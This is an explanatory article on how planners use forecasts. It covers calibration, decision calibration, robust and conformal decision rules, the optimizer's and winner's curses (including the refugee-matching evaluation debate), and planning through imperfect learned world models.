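The extra information may also be another forecast. Suppose two calibrated forecasters each give a 50% chance of a flood in half of all weeks and no chance in the rest, and they both say 50% in a quarter of weeks. Because each forecaster is calibrated, floods happen in a quarter of all weeks. They never happen when either forecaster says 0%, so a flood is certain whenever both say 50%. A planner who follows one forecaster puts up the barrier in half of all weeks, at an average cost of 5 units. A planner who uses both forecasts puts it up in only a quarter of weeks, which halves the cost.

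Two calibrated forecasts rarely settle how a planner should act. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) examines what payoff a planner can guarantee from calibration alone, without knowing what evidence each forecaster used or how the evidence overlaps. Even by this cautious standard, combining the forecasts can beat every rule that relies on a single forecaster.

### Many outcomes and decision calibration

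A forecast for several outcomes is a list of probabilities, and full calibration has to hold separately for every list the forecaster might issue. Even if every probability is a multiple of 10%, there are 11 possible forecasts for two outcomes, 66 for three, 8,008 for seven and about 20 million for twenty. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) shows that the data needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

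Forecasters therefore usually run a weaker check, such as whether the most likely outcome occurs as often as stated. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) showed that this check is enough for a planner who either names the most likely outcome or declines to answer for a fixed penalty. It isn't enough for a hospital that considers missing a melanoma far worse than treating a harmless mole.

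Their alternative, decision calibration, starts from the planner's choices. A difference between two forecasts matters to a planner only if it changes the action, so the forecasts need to be right only on average within each group of cases where the planner does the same thing. Let Y be a list with a 1 for the outcome that occurred and a 0 for every other outcome. For each action a, decision calibration requires

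E[(Y − f)·1{the planner takes action a}] = 0,

where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a forecaster says 4% in half of the weeks when the town leaves its barrier down and 8% in the other half. If floods occur in 6% of these weeks, the forecasts are decision-calibrated for the town in those weeks, regardless of how many floods follow each forecast. The town's average cost is then 6, as it expected. A neighbour with a threshold of 5% acts differently on the two forecasts, so it needs each one to be right on its own.

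One forecaster can serve many planners at once. Zhao and colleagues consider every possible planner with at most K actions, and correct a forecaster for all of them by repeating three steps:

1. Search for the planner whose groups of cases show the largest average gaps between forecast and outcome.
2. Shift the forecasts in each group by that group's gap.
3. Stop when no planner's gaps exceed a chosen tolerance.

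The data this requires grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes and actions, and the correction doesn't increase the forecasts' squared error, apart from sampling error. The search in step 1 is the difficult part, and Zhao and colleagues use an approximate version in practice. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum later showed that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even for planners with two actions.

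They tested the method on a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven conditions with about 90% accuracy. For a hospital choosing between treatment and no treatment, the true loss was generally much greater than the loss calculated from the network's probabilities. After the correction, the two almost matched. They also tried 500 random loss functions with three actions each. The correction again brought calculated and true losses closer together, but the decisions improved only slightly. With photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, the benefits were smaller and the correction was more prone to overfitting.

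The main benefit in these tests was fewer surprises, which still matters to a hospital that has to budget for its mistakes. Zhao and colleagues warn that the guarantee covers the hospital's patients as a group, so the hospital can't promise any individual patient that the expected loss is low.

### Acting on a partial guarantee

There may be a better way to use decision-calibrated forecasts than acting on them as given. In the example of the 4% and 8% forecasts, floods might follow 12% of the 4% forecasts and none of the 8% forecasts. The town would then do better to put up the barrier at 4% and leave it down at 8%. But the town doesn't know this, and the same guarantee would also hold if the forecasts were exactly right.

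Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, ask what a planner should do in this position. They describe a partial guarantee by a set of tests. Each test is a function h that gives weights to forecasts, and the forecaster passes if its weighted errors average zero. Write q(v) for the true average outcome when the forecast is v. The planner doesn't know q, but it knows that q belongs to the set Q of all possible realities that satisfy

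E[h(f)·(q(f) − f)] = 0 for every test h.

The robust rule maximizes the planner's expected utility in the worst reality consistent with the tests the forecaster has passed. If the forecaster passes every possible test, only q(v) = v remains possible, and the robust rule is best response, which means choosing the action that would be best if the forecast were correct. If the forecaster has passed no tests, every reality is possible, so the planner should ignore the forecast and choose the action with the best worst case.

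Kiyani and colleagues prove that the rule becomes plain best response as soon as the tests the forecaster passes include those for decision calibration, one for each action. The rule therefore doesn't move gradually from caution to trust as the forecaster passes more tests.

Let V be the expected utility that the planner calculates for best response by taking the forecasts as true. Decision calibration fixes the average outcome in each group of cases that share an action, and expected utility depends only on that average, so best response yields exactly V in every reality in Q. In one of those realities the forecasts are right, and no other rule can yield more than V there. Every other rule's worst case is therefore V or lower. Extra tests remove realities from Q but never the one in which the forecasts are right, so the argument still holds.

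In the example, leaving the barrier down costs the town an average of 6 under any true flood rates consistent with the guarantee. Raising it only when the forecast is 4% would cost 5 if floods followed 12% of those forecasts and none of the others, but 9 if the forecasts were right.

With weaker guarantees, the robust rule can look odd. Suppose forecasts have been corrected in bins, and those between 0% and 20% average 7% and are followed by floods 7% of the time. Under the robust rule, the town should then leave its barrier down even when the forecast is 15%. The correction doesn't show which forecasts within the bin are more dangerous, so the rule uses the bin's average.

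Ordinary training can provide some guarantees by itself. If a network's last layer is linear and training has fully minimised its squared error, its errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts. Kiyani and colleagues used this property to derive robust rules for two small problems: choosing how many staff a bike-hire scheme needs each day, and how much to invest in Californian housing. They compared each robust rule with best response on real outcomes, and on artificial outcomes constructed to be as bad as possible for one rule or the other while keeping the errors uncorrelated with the forecasts.

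| Problem and outcomes | Average utility of best response | Average utility of the robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bikes, real outcomes | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bikes, worst outcomes for best response | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Bikes, worst outcomes for the robust rule | 0.402 | 0.410 |
| Housing, real outcomes | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing, worst outcomes for best response | 0.155 | 0.166 |
| Housing, worst outcomes for the robust rule | 0.160 | 0.164 |

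Compared with best response, the robust rule lost 2% to 4% of the utility on real outcomes and gained 5% to 7% on outcomes chosen to hurt best response. The gains confirm the mathematics, but they don't show that such outcomes are likely. If the planner of a bike scheme expected the future to resemble either the real outcomes or the worst ones for best response, they would need to give the worst ones at least a 37% chance for the robust rule to be the better choice. For housing, the threshold is 45%.

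These results also require expected utility to be linear in whatever the forecaster predicts. This holds automatically if the forecast gives a probability for every outcome. It may not hold if the forecast gives only an average, such as the mean crest of a river, because flood damage doesn't rise in proportion to the water level. The forecaster can add quantities, such as the chance of the river passing each height, until the planner's loss is linear in them, but this may take a great many. In *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove that the number of cases needed to check decision calibration with m such quantities grows at least as fast as √m.

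The difficulty comes from planners who switch abruptly between actions at a threshold. Tang and colleagues instead consider planners who choose each action with probability proportional to exp(−β × predicted loss), so a small change in the forecast changes their behaviour only slightly. The amount of data required then no longer depends on m. A larger β makes the planner's behaviour closer to best response.

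### Planners who want a guarantee

Some planners care less about average utility than about a level they can count on. An error bar or prediction set suits this aim better than a full distribution. Suppose the set C contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − α. For each action, the planner finds the lowest utility that any outcome in C would give, then chooses the action for which this is highest. Call that action a* and its lowest utility w.

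If the outcome falls inside C, the utility of a* is at least w, by the definition of w. The outcome falls inside C with a probability of at least 1 − α, so

P(u(a*, Y) ≥ w) ≥ 1 − α.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025), by Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, shows that a planner who knows only such a set can't do better in the worst case, as long as α is below one half. The proof needs no assumption about which outcomes in C are more likely.

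The town from the first section, which is choosing the height of a permanent levee, can use this rule. Its forecast is a bell curve centered on 49 feet with a standard deviation of 2 feet, so the 90% error bar runs from 45.7 to 52.3 feet. Each foot of levee above 49 costs 1 unit, and overtopping costs 100. Building to 52.3 feet gives the best worst case within that range and guarantees, with at least 90% probability, a total cost of at most 3.3 units.

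This error bar is wasteful because half of its misses are harmless low crests. A 90% set that includes every crest up to 51.6 feet would let the town guarantee a cost of 2.6 with the same probability. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves that a planner loses nothing by using a set if it is the right one. An action's value at risk is the highest utility it achieves with probability 1 − α. The planner can get the largest value at risk by applying the worst-case rule to the set of outcomes in which the best action reaches that value. But designing this set requires knowing the planner's utility and the true distribution. An ordinary error bar still gives a valid guarantee, but usually a weaker one.

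Value at risk also doesn't measure how bad the remaining cases are. Planning with it is meant to be cautious, but here it leads to a levee of 51.6 feet, lower than the best response of 53.9 feet. The lower levee has a 10% chance of being overtopped, so its expected total cost is 12.6 units, compared with 5.6 for the best response. Choosing a smaller α helps, since with a 99% set the town would build to 53.7 feet and expect a cost of about 5.7. Simeone also suggests looking at the average utility in the worst α of cases, which for the 51.6-foot levee is a cost of 102.6.

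Real forecasters don't know the true distribution, so Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues developed a method called Risk-Averse Calibration. It builds prediction sets from any model's probabilities and the planner's utility, then adjusts one number on held-out cases until the sets have the required coverage. Like other conformal methods, it needs the new case to be exchangeable with the held-out ones. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the guaranteed utility will be lower. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendations, it gave higher utility than other conformal methods at the same level of safety.

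The method's guarantee has the same weakness as any guarantee of average coverage. The method maximizes average guaranteed utility, so it tends to cover cases where coverage lowers that utility only slightly and allow misses where coverage would lower it a lot. The researchers note that their approach extends to guarantees within groups named in advance, and a planner who faces a few dangerous kinds of case should ask for a guarantee for each of them.

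### Measuring the cost of misplaced trust

When calibration isn't perfect, a planner may want to know how much it loses by trusting the forecasts anyway. Swap regret measures this by asking how much the planner could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another, for example by putting up the barrier every time it had decided to leave it down. If a(f) is the best response to forecast f and σ is a rule for swapping actions,

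swap regret = max over σ of E[u(σ(a(f)), Y) − u(a(f), Y)].

The overconfident forecaster from the second section says 20% when the true frequency is 30% and 80% when it is 70%, equally often. If a town's barrier costs 50 units and a flood does 100 units of damage, the town is right to leave the barrier down at 20% and put it up at 80%, so it has no swap regret. If the barrier costs 25 units, the town still leaves it down at 20%, but floods cost it an average of 30 units in those weeks. Putting the barrier up would save 5 units in half of all weeks, so the town's swap regret is 2.5 units a week on average.

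The harm therefore depends on who uses the forecast. Calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024, is the largest swap regret that any planner could suffer, with utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is zero only if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. They also proved that

ECE² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2·ECE.

The overconfident forecaster's expected calibration error is 0.10, so the most vulnerable planner loses between 0.01 and 0.20 of its utility range. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) gives a related result for a single planner by treating the planner's utility as a scoring rule. If that treatment is right, the reliability term, computed with this rule instead of the Brier score, exactly equals the planner's regret from best response.

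No finite record is enough to estimate calibration decision loss in general, for much the same reason as with the ECE. If every forecast is different, someone with hindsight can pick the best action for each one. The 2025–2026 papers offer two ways around this.

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues limit which corrections can be chosen in hindsight. If a correction must keep forecasts in the same order, so that a higher forecast never ends up below a lower one, a reasonable amount of data is enough to estimate the loss. This is also manageable if the order can reverse only a limited number of times. Requiring smooth corrections is not enough, because a smooth curve can still cross a planner's threshold any number of times. Each crossing changes the action, however small the movement, so a correction chosen in hindsight can again fit any record.

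Their results support two common methods of recalibration. Isotonic regression fits a single correction that preserves the order of the forecasts, and for every planner this correction does nearly as well as the best order-preserving one. Sorting forecasts into bins that hold equal numbers of forecasts has a similar guarantee. In the example where floods follow 12% of the 4% forecasts and none of the 8% ones, isotonic regression can't fully correct the forecasts, because that would mean reversing their order. Binning can fully correct them if the two forecasts fall into different bins.

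Bairaktari and colleagues allow every correction, but their planner rounds each forecast to a grid before choosing the best response. Many cases then share a forecast and can't be corrected separately in hindsight. The grid used in their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, balances rounding error against calibration error. If the measure is 0.02, for example, the planner should round each forecast to a multiple of 1/64, choosing up or down at random so that the average doesn't change. Its swap regret will then be at most four times the measure, or 0.08.

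The error in estimating this measure from T cases shrinks roughly as 1/√T, and Bairaktari and colleagues prove that it can't shrink much faster for any measure with the same guarantee. Halving the error takes about four times as many cases, compared with eight times as many for the binned ECE. But a guarantee that covers every possible planner is still loose. If we ignore constants, a thousand cases leave an error of about 0.03, and four times that is 12% of the utility range. For the town with the levee, that would be about 12 units, more than twice its total expected cost.

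A planner that knows its own utility can run a more useful check, and it should not assume that good training has made this unnecessary. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) points out that perfectly minimizing a proper score would lead to optimal decisions, but real models have limited data and capacity, and their training does not account for where errors do the most harm.

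The town with the temporary barrier needs to compare the average forecast with how often floods occurred, once for the weeks when it left the barrier down and once for the weeks when it put the barrier up. Ten years of weekly forecasts would include about 416 that gave a 5% chance of a flood, and about 21 floods should occur in those weeks. If the true rate were 15%, there would be about 62, far too many to be a coincidence. The town has to repeat the check if the price of the barrier changes, because that changes the threshold for putting it up, and so which forecasts fall in each group.

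## Why does picking the best-looking plan make its forecast too optimistic?

A planner that compares several plans and picks the one with the highest estimated value will usually get less than that estimate. This happens even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning their errors average zero. Errors make some plans look better than they are and others worse, and the plan that looks best is likely to have an error in its favour. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer’s Curse*.

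### The size of the overestimate

Let μᵢ be the true value of option i and Vᵢ an unbiased estimate of it. The planner picks the option with the highest estimate, which we can call option w, for winner. The average of a maximum is never less than the maximum of the averages, so

E[V_w] = E[max Vᵢ] ≥ max μᵢ ≥ E[μ_w].

The left side is what the planner expects to get on average, and the right side is what it really gets. The two differ whenever errors can change which option looks best.

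In Smith and Winkler's illustration, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the planner overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 on average. With thirty options the overestimate is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). It grows slowly after that, to about 2.5 standard deviations for a hundred options and 4.9 for a million. A program searching through sequences of actions can easily reach a million options.

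The overestimate is largest when the options are equally valuable, because the choice then depends only on the errors. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time but still overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. (The original paper reported 0.22 because of a simulation mistake.) When they are two standard deviations apart, the planner picks the best one 92% of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.21.

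The curse is also weaker if the errors are correlated. An error that raises every estimate equally doesn't change which option ranks first, so picking the best-looking option doesn't make that error larger. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the overestimate is 71% as large as it would be with independent errors.

### Error bars after selection

Selection damages error bars too. Suppose each estimate comes with a 95% error bar, Vᵢ ± 1.96, and all the true values are zero. The winner's error bar contains the true value if the highest estimate lies between −1.96 and 1.96. Each estimate has a 97.5% chance of falling below 1.96, and a 2.5% chance of falling below −1.96. For k independent estimates, the winner's coverage is therefore

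0.975ᵏ − 0.025ᵏ.

| Number of options | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations | Coverage of the winner's 95% error bar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 93% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 78% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 47% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8% |

With two options, the chosen plan's error bar still contains the true value exactly 95% of the time, but almost all the misses are now cases where the plan turns out worse than forecast. With a hundred options, the chosen plan will nearly always turn out worse than its error bar allows. About 95 of the hundred error bars still contain the true value, so checking them all would reveal nothing wrong, but the planner has nearly always picked one of the few that miss.

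This is consistent with the theorem that a planner who acts on fully calibrated forecasts gets the utility it expects, because estimates can be unbiased without being calibrated. A test for bias groups cases by their true value, while a test of calibration groups them by their estimate. The estimates in the example are unbiased, but they are badly calibrated because options with an estimate of 2 have an average true value of zero.

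### Why the least certain options win

The planner may also choose badly if some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the town with the levee is comparing 30 plans for flood defence. The true savings from such plans have a mean of 10 units and a standard deviation of 4. Engineers have studied 15 of the plans thoroughly, and the errors in those estimates have a standard deviation of 2 units. The other 15 plans are new ideas that are just as good on average, but the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 8 units.

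The best-looking well-studied plan is estimated to save 17.8 units on average but actually saves 16.2. The best-looking new idea is estimated to save 25.5 on average but actually saves only 13.1. A town that picks the plan with the highest estimate will choose a new idea more than nine times in ten, and will usually do worse than if it had ignored the new ideas.

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal found much the same in a simulation of charitable programmes. Speculative programmes had the same spread of true effects as well-studied ones, but the errors in their estimates were four times as large. A speculative programme had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and a donor who ignored speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives on average.

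### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior. If true values follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ_μ, and the estimate's error has standard deviation σ_V, Bayes' rule gives a corrected estimate of

m + (V − m)·σ_μ² / (σ_μ² + σ_V²).

The fraction at the end is how much of the estimate's distance from the prior mean the planner should believe. It is 16/(16 + 4), or 80%, for the town's well-studied plans and 16/(16 + 64), or 20%, for the new ideas. An estimate of 15 units for a well-studied plan shrinks to 14, while an estimate of 20 for a new idea shrinks to 12, so the town should choose the well-studied plan.

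The proof that this removes the curse is short. Let V stand for all the estimates together, and let the corrected estimate of each option be E[μᵢ | V], its average true value given everything the planner has seen. The planner uses only V to choose the winner, so once we know V, we also know which option wins. The winner's average true value given V is therefore its corrected estimate, whatever V is, and

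E[μ_w − corrected estimate of w] = 0.

The same argument applies to error bars. Suppose all 30 plans have errors of 4 units. The highest estimate then averages 21.6 units, but that plan actually saves only 15.8 on average. The uncorrected 95% error bar, 7.8 units either side of the estimate, contains the plan's true saving about 75% of the time. The corrected estimate averages 15.8, and its error bar, 5.5 units either side, contains the true saving 95% of the time.

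In this case the correction doesn't change the town's choice, because every estimate shrinks by the same proportion. Andrew Gelman points out in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the optimizer isn't necessarily making bad decisions, but a naive estimate of their results is too high. The overestimate still matters if the town has to set a budget or decide whether any plan is worth its cost.

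The proof requires the planner to take all the estimates into account. Suppose the severity of future floods also raises or lowers all the plans' savings together, with a standard deviation of 4 units. If the town corrects each estimate separately, every one is calibrated, but the winner's corrected estimate averages 17.7 units while the plan saves an average of only 15.8. The other 29 estimates contain information about this shared effect, and the winner's estimate is by definition higher than theirs.

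### Where does the prior come from?

Muehlhauser, then at an AI research institute, called this solution "rather straightforward". Christian Smith, who had spent two and a half years as an analyst at GiveWell, which recommends charities by their estimated cost-effectiveness, disagrees in *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), published on the website Coverage Critic. He accepts that the Bayesian correction may be excellent for an organisation with long records of both its estimates and the results. But most charitable programmes have no such record, and many causes are new. He thinks planners who invent a prior to fill the gap are replacing a hard problem with an easy formula whose inputs they don't have. His remark that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution" expresses a broader doubt about precise probabilities.

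If the town's prior is wrong, its correction can be much too weak or too strong. Suppose the town believes that the true savings of its 30 plans have a standard deviation of 4 units when it is really 1, and the errors in its estimates also have a standard deviation of 4. On average, the winner's raw estimate is 18.4 units, its corrected estimate is 14.2 and its true savings are 10.5, so the correction removes only about half of the overestimate. Now suppose the town believes the standard deviation of true savings is 1 when it is really 4. The winner's raw estimate then averages 21.6 units, its corrected estimate 10.7 and its true savings 15.8. The corrected estimate is 5.1 units too low, nearly as large an error as the original overestimate of 5.8, and the town might reject a plan worth building.

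The proof doesn't rule this out, because it takes the averages under the planner's own prior. A planner with any prior expects no disappointment, just as Dawid's coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated.

But a planner can't avoid the problem by refusing to choose a prior. Taking estimates at face value gives the same answer as using a prior with infinite spread, which would allow one flood plan to be a million times better than another, and hardly anyone believes that. Christian Smith recommends favouring options that look promising under several different models. This can reduce the errors, but if a planner picks the option that looks good under the most models, luck has probably raised that option's count too.

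The town can also use the estimates themselves to help set a prior. If it knows the variance of its errors, it can subtract that from the variance of its 30 estimates to get a rough measure of how much the true values differ. If the true values had a standard deviation of 4 units, the result would average 16, with a standard error of about 8. That is precise enough to cast doubt on a standard deviation of 1, but not to give an exact figure. This works only if the options are comparable and the town knows how noisy its estimates are. Christian Smith thinks planners with speculative options usually lack that knowledge.

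GiveWell's practice lies between the two positions. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023), it says it mostly guards against the curse by using judgement, rather than a formal prior, to adjust the inputs to its models. For example, one trial found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their adult income by 10%, but GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect. It counts 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements, and takes the results for seasonal malaria drugs more or less at face value because the trials were good and their results were consistent.

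The statistician Noah Haber advised GiveWell to rank programmes by a cautious figure, such as the 20th percentile of their possible cost-effectiveness. GiveWell replied that this would penalise uncertain programmes twice, since it had already shrunk their inputs. The reply is sound if the inputs have been shrunk, but GiveWell found cases where they hadn't been. To account for insecticide resistance, it had reduced the estimated benefit of mosquito nets by 59% in Chad and 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, and it thought most of that difference was probably noise in the tests. GiveWell also acknowledges that it seldom learns a programme's true effect, so it can't tell whether its adjustments are the right size.

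So the dispute is more about how often planners have a usable prior than about the mathematics. The town's flood plans are similar enough to supply one. For a new plan with no comparable record, any correction is largely a judgement, but a planner who makes no correction is assuming that the estimates contain no noise.

### Corrections that use fresh data

A planner with experimental data can often avoid choosing a prior. It can pick the best-looking plan using half the data and estimate that plan's value from the other half, whose errors did not affect the choice. To use all the data, it can then swap the halves and average the results, a method called cross-fitting.

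*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that the best correction depends on what the planner wants to know. Suppose the option with the highest estimate is forecast at 20 but is truly worth 14, while the best option is worth 16. The forecast is 6 too high for the chosen option and 4 too high for the best one available. The difference of 2 is the planner's regret, the value lost by choosing the wrong option. In the paper's simulated experiments, cross-fitting removed bias best when the options were similar, while the uncorrected estimate was best when they differed a lot. To keep regret low, the planner should use all the data and choose the option with the highest uncorrected estimate.

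Corrections also tend to make an estimate more variable, so a company testing new versions of its website might no longer be able to tell whether the winner beats the current one.

### When a model evaluates its own choices

Fresh data removes the winner's curse only if the new estimates are unbiased. That assumption is reasonable for the average result of each option in an experiment, but often false for a model that predicts what would happen if a person received a different treatment. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines planners who use such a model to choose a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each case. The planners then use the same model, or one of the same kind, to predict how much the policy will improve results. The paper calls this model-based evaluation.

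The practice is common. The researchers searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimated a model from data, used it to optimise decisions and reported a gain. An AI model narrowed 875 search results to 111, and the researchers read those and kept 55. Fifty-three of the 55 relied on model-based evaluation, and 35 of those 53 used exactly the same model to choose the policy and to evaluate it. The most common defence, offered in 25 papers, was that the model was accurate. Nineteen said their results were stable, and seven said their predictions were calibrated. Only nine gave a confidence interval for the gain, and none of the intervals allowed for the effect of optimising.

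To test the method, Bastani and colleagues simulated the work of an American agency that assigns refugees to cities and hopes they will find jobs within 90 days. They built the simulation so that no assignment could improve on a random one. Each refugee's chance of finding a job was the average of a personal score and a city score, and no type of refugee did especially well in any particular city. For example, if two refugees have personal scores of 60% and 20%, and two cities have scores of 50% and 10%, the expected number of jobs is 0.7 whichever refugee goes to the better city. Since each city had a fixed number of places, rearranging the refugees could change who was likely to find work without changing the expected number of jobs.

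The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, then had a program assign 1,000 new ones to 43 cities to maximise predicted employment. They repeated this 250 times. With boosted decision trees, the type of model used in an influential 2018 study by Kirk Bansak and colleagues, model-based evaluation showed a false gain in employment of around 60%. Earlier studies of real refugees had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains, although the order changed in other versions of the simulation.

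The predictions were accurate and calibrated on average, but the program favoured the highest ones. It had 43 predictions for each refugee, and the highest of 43 independent errors is about 2.2 standard deviations above zero. Limited places kept it from sending everyone to their top city, but it could still favour pairings whose predictions were too high. A check against past placements mixes those pairings with all the others, so it can miss the overestimates.

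Splitting the data doesn't solve this either. If R is the model's error for a given person and action, then

average reported value = true value + average of R over the actions chosen.

Suppose the planner evaluates the policy with a second model, trained on separate data. Random errors in the second model are independent of the choice of policy, so they average out. But if both models are wrong in the same places, the policy favours actions that the second model also overrates. Bastani and colleagues give two simple examples.

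In one example, the planner chooses a dose between 0 and 1. The benefit rises steadily to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. A straight line through the origin fits almost perfectly, with a typical error of about 6, nearly all of it from the last hundredth of the range. But the line keeps rising, so the planner chooses a dose of 1, expects a benefit of 99.5 and gets nothing. With unlimited data, a second sample would produce exactly the same line.

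The other example has a model capable of describing the truth. Nearly all past refugees went to city B, and their prospects depended only on a personal characteristic x, with an effect of b per unit. Most modern methods penalise large coefficients to avoid fitting noise. With this penalty, the model attributes half the effect to x and half to the combination of x with city B. For people in city B, the two halves add up to the right answer. But the model wrongly predicts that people with low values of x would lose only half as much in city A, so the planner sends them there and expects a gain of about 0.2b per person. A second sample from the same city leads to the same mistake. (Enough data from city A would correct it.)

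Another common check, retraining the models on resampled versions of the data, also failed in the refugee simulation. It left the false gains unchanged for one type of model and smaller but still large for boosted trees. It removed most of the false gain for random forests, but not in other versions of the simulation.

### Checking the gains without a model

If past assignments were random, a planner can estimate a policy's value without predicting anything. Some refugees will, by chance, have gone to the city that the policy recommends. Inverse probability weighting, or IPW, uses the results of these refugees alone and gives each a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability of being sent to that city. The estimated employment rate is

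Σ(Y/p) / Σ(1/p), summed over the matching refugees,

where Y is 1 for a refugee who found work and 0 for one who didn't. The weights make up for the fact that matches are rarer in small cities. This avoids the curse, as long as the planner didn't use the same refugees' results to choose the policy. But if 1,000 refugees had gone to 43 cities with equal probability, only about 23 would match, so the estimate would vary widely from one sample to another.

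Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the 2018 team before publishing it. In response, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, re-evaluated their policies with real placements, which the agency had made roughly at random. Besides IPW, they used augmented IPW (AIPW), which starts from a model's predictions and corrects them with the model's weighted errors for refugees whose actual city matched the recommended one. If the assignment probabilities are right, this correction works even when the model is wrong. A local version replaces those probabilities with the share of refugees recommended for each city who actually went there.

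The table shows the estimated rise in the employment rate, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The actual rate was about 34% in both datasets.

| Method | Data and models from the 2018 study | Updated data and models |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| IPW | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| AIPW | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| AIPW, local version | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |

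Bansak and colleagues conclude that the curse did not produce their original gains. They suggest that their models' predictions may have been conservative, and so too low for the best matches. Their updated analysis used a Bayesian model, which shrinks estimates towards the average, much as Smith and Winkler recommend. They note that this protects against the curse only if the prior is reasonable.

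Their results make a real gain likely. They estimated the gain in ten set-ups, using three methods in each, and 24 of the 30 confidence intervals had lower ends at or above zero. But the analyses are far from independent because they reuse many of the same refugees, and the estimates range from 1.6 to 20.7 points. The intervals are also too wide to confirm the model's figures. In the 2018 data, a true gain of 6 points, less than half of what the model predicted, would be consistent with all three of the other estimates.

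This doesn't contradict the simulation, because Bastani and colleagues said the simulation didn't prove the real policies ineffective. An agency deciding whether to adopt the algorithm now has fair evidence that it would help, but should not plan on the full 13 points.

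## What happens when a planner searches through a learned model?

In the refugee simulation, the planner had a fixed list of 43 cities for each person. A planner with a learned world model generates its own options and can try thousands of them in the model before acting. This often produces good plans, but it can also produce plans that work only inside the model. The error bars may not reveal the problem, because the search favours plans whose error bars are too narrow.

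### How the search works

Given a state and an action, a world model predicts the next state, such as a robot's position or a compressed version of what its camera will see. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied planners that search such models with the cross-entropy method, a widely used procedure. In one task, called Wall, a simulated agent has to go through a door in a wall to reach a goal. The planner takes five steps:

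1. Draw 300 random sequences of 25 actions.
2. Feed the current state and the first actions of each sequence into the model, then feed the predicted state back in with the next actions, and continue to the end. Researchers call this a rollout.
3. Score each sequence by how close its last predicted state is to the goal.
4. Keep the 30 best sequences and draw 300 new ones that resemble them.
5. After 30 rounds, act on the average of the best sequences.

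The planner tries 9,000 sequences in all. Many planners then carry out only part of the plan, observe where they have ended up and search again, which gives mistakes less time to build up.

### How errors build up along a rollout

A rollout uses the model's predictions as inputs, so errors carry over from one step to the next. Suppose a model predicts a river's level one day ahead with an error of 0.1 foot (one standard deviation), a planner runs it forward for 25 days, and the daily errors add up. If the daily errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total error is 0.1 × √25, or 0.5 foot. If the error stays the same throughout a rollout, too high in some rollouts and too low in others, the standard deviation is 0.1 × 25, or 2.5 feet. The one-day error bars can be calibrated in both cases.

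A guarantee about one step is hard to extend to a whole plan. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) uses conformal prediction to put error bars on a robot's predicted movements. Its guarantee covers a single step, and the planner uses a heuristic to extend the error bars further ahead. The heuristic worked well in tests on four maps, where the robot slowed down in uncertain areas and reached its goals safely.

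Predicted states may look normal even when they are wrong. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) ran a world model forward in a simulated maze. By step 17, the imagined agent was in a part of the maze that the real agent never visited, but the predicted state was still plausible. They then trained a separate network on real transitions to flag impossible predictions. Its best AUROC was 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing.

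*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) works out how much damage this can do. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any set of next states. Let H be the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead the planner looks, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The paper's concern is with reversals, in which the model prefers one policy and reality favours another. Rearranging its formula shows that both preferences can be as strong as

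δ·H(H − 1) / (1 + δ·(H − 1)).

With δ at 0.01, this is 0.8 out of a possible total reward of 10 over a horizon of 10 steps, and about 50 out of 100 over 100 steps. These are worst cases, and a typical model might do far less harm. The paper also proves that if a planner can choose from a continuous range of policies, some reversal exists unless the model ranks the policies in their true order or rates them all the same. The reversal may be tiny, though, and the planner may never come across it.

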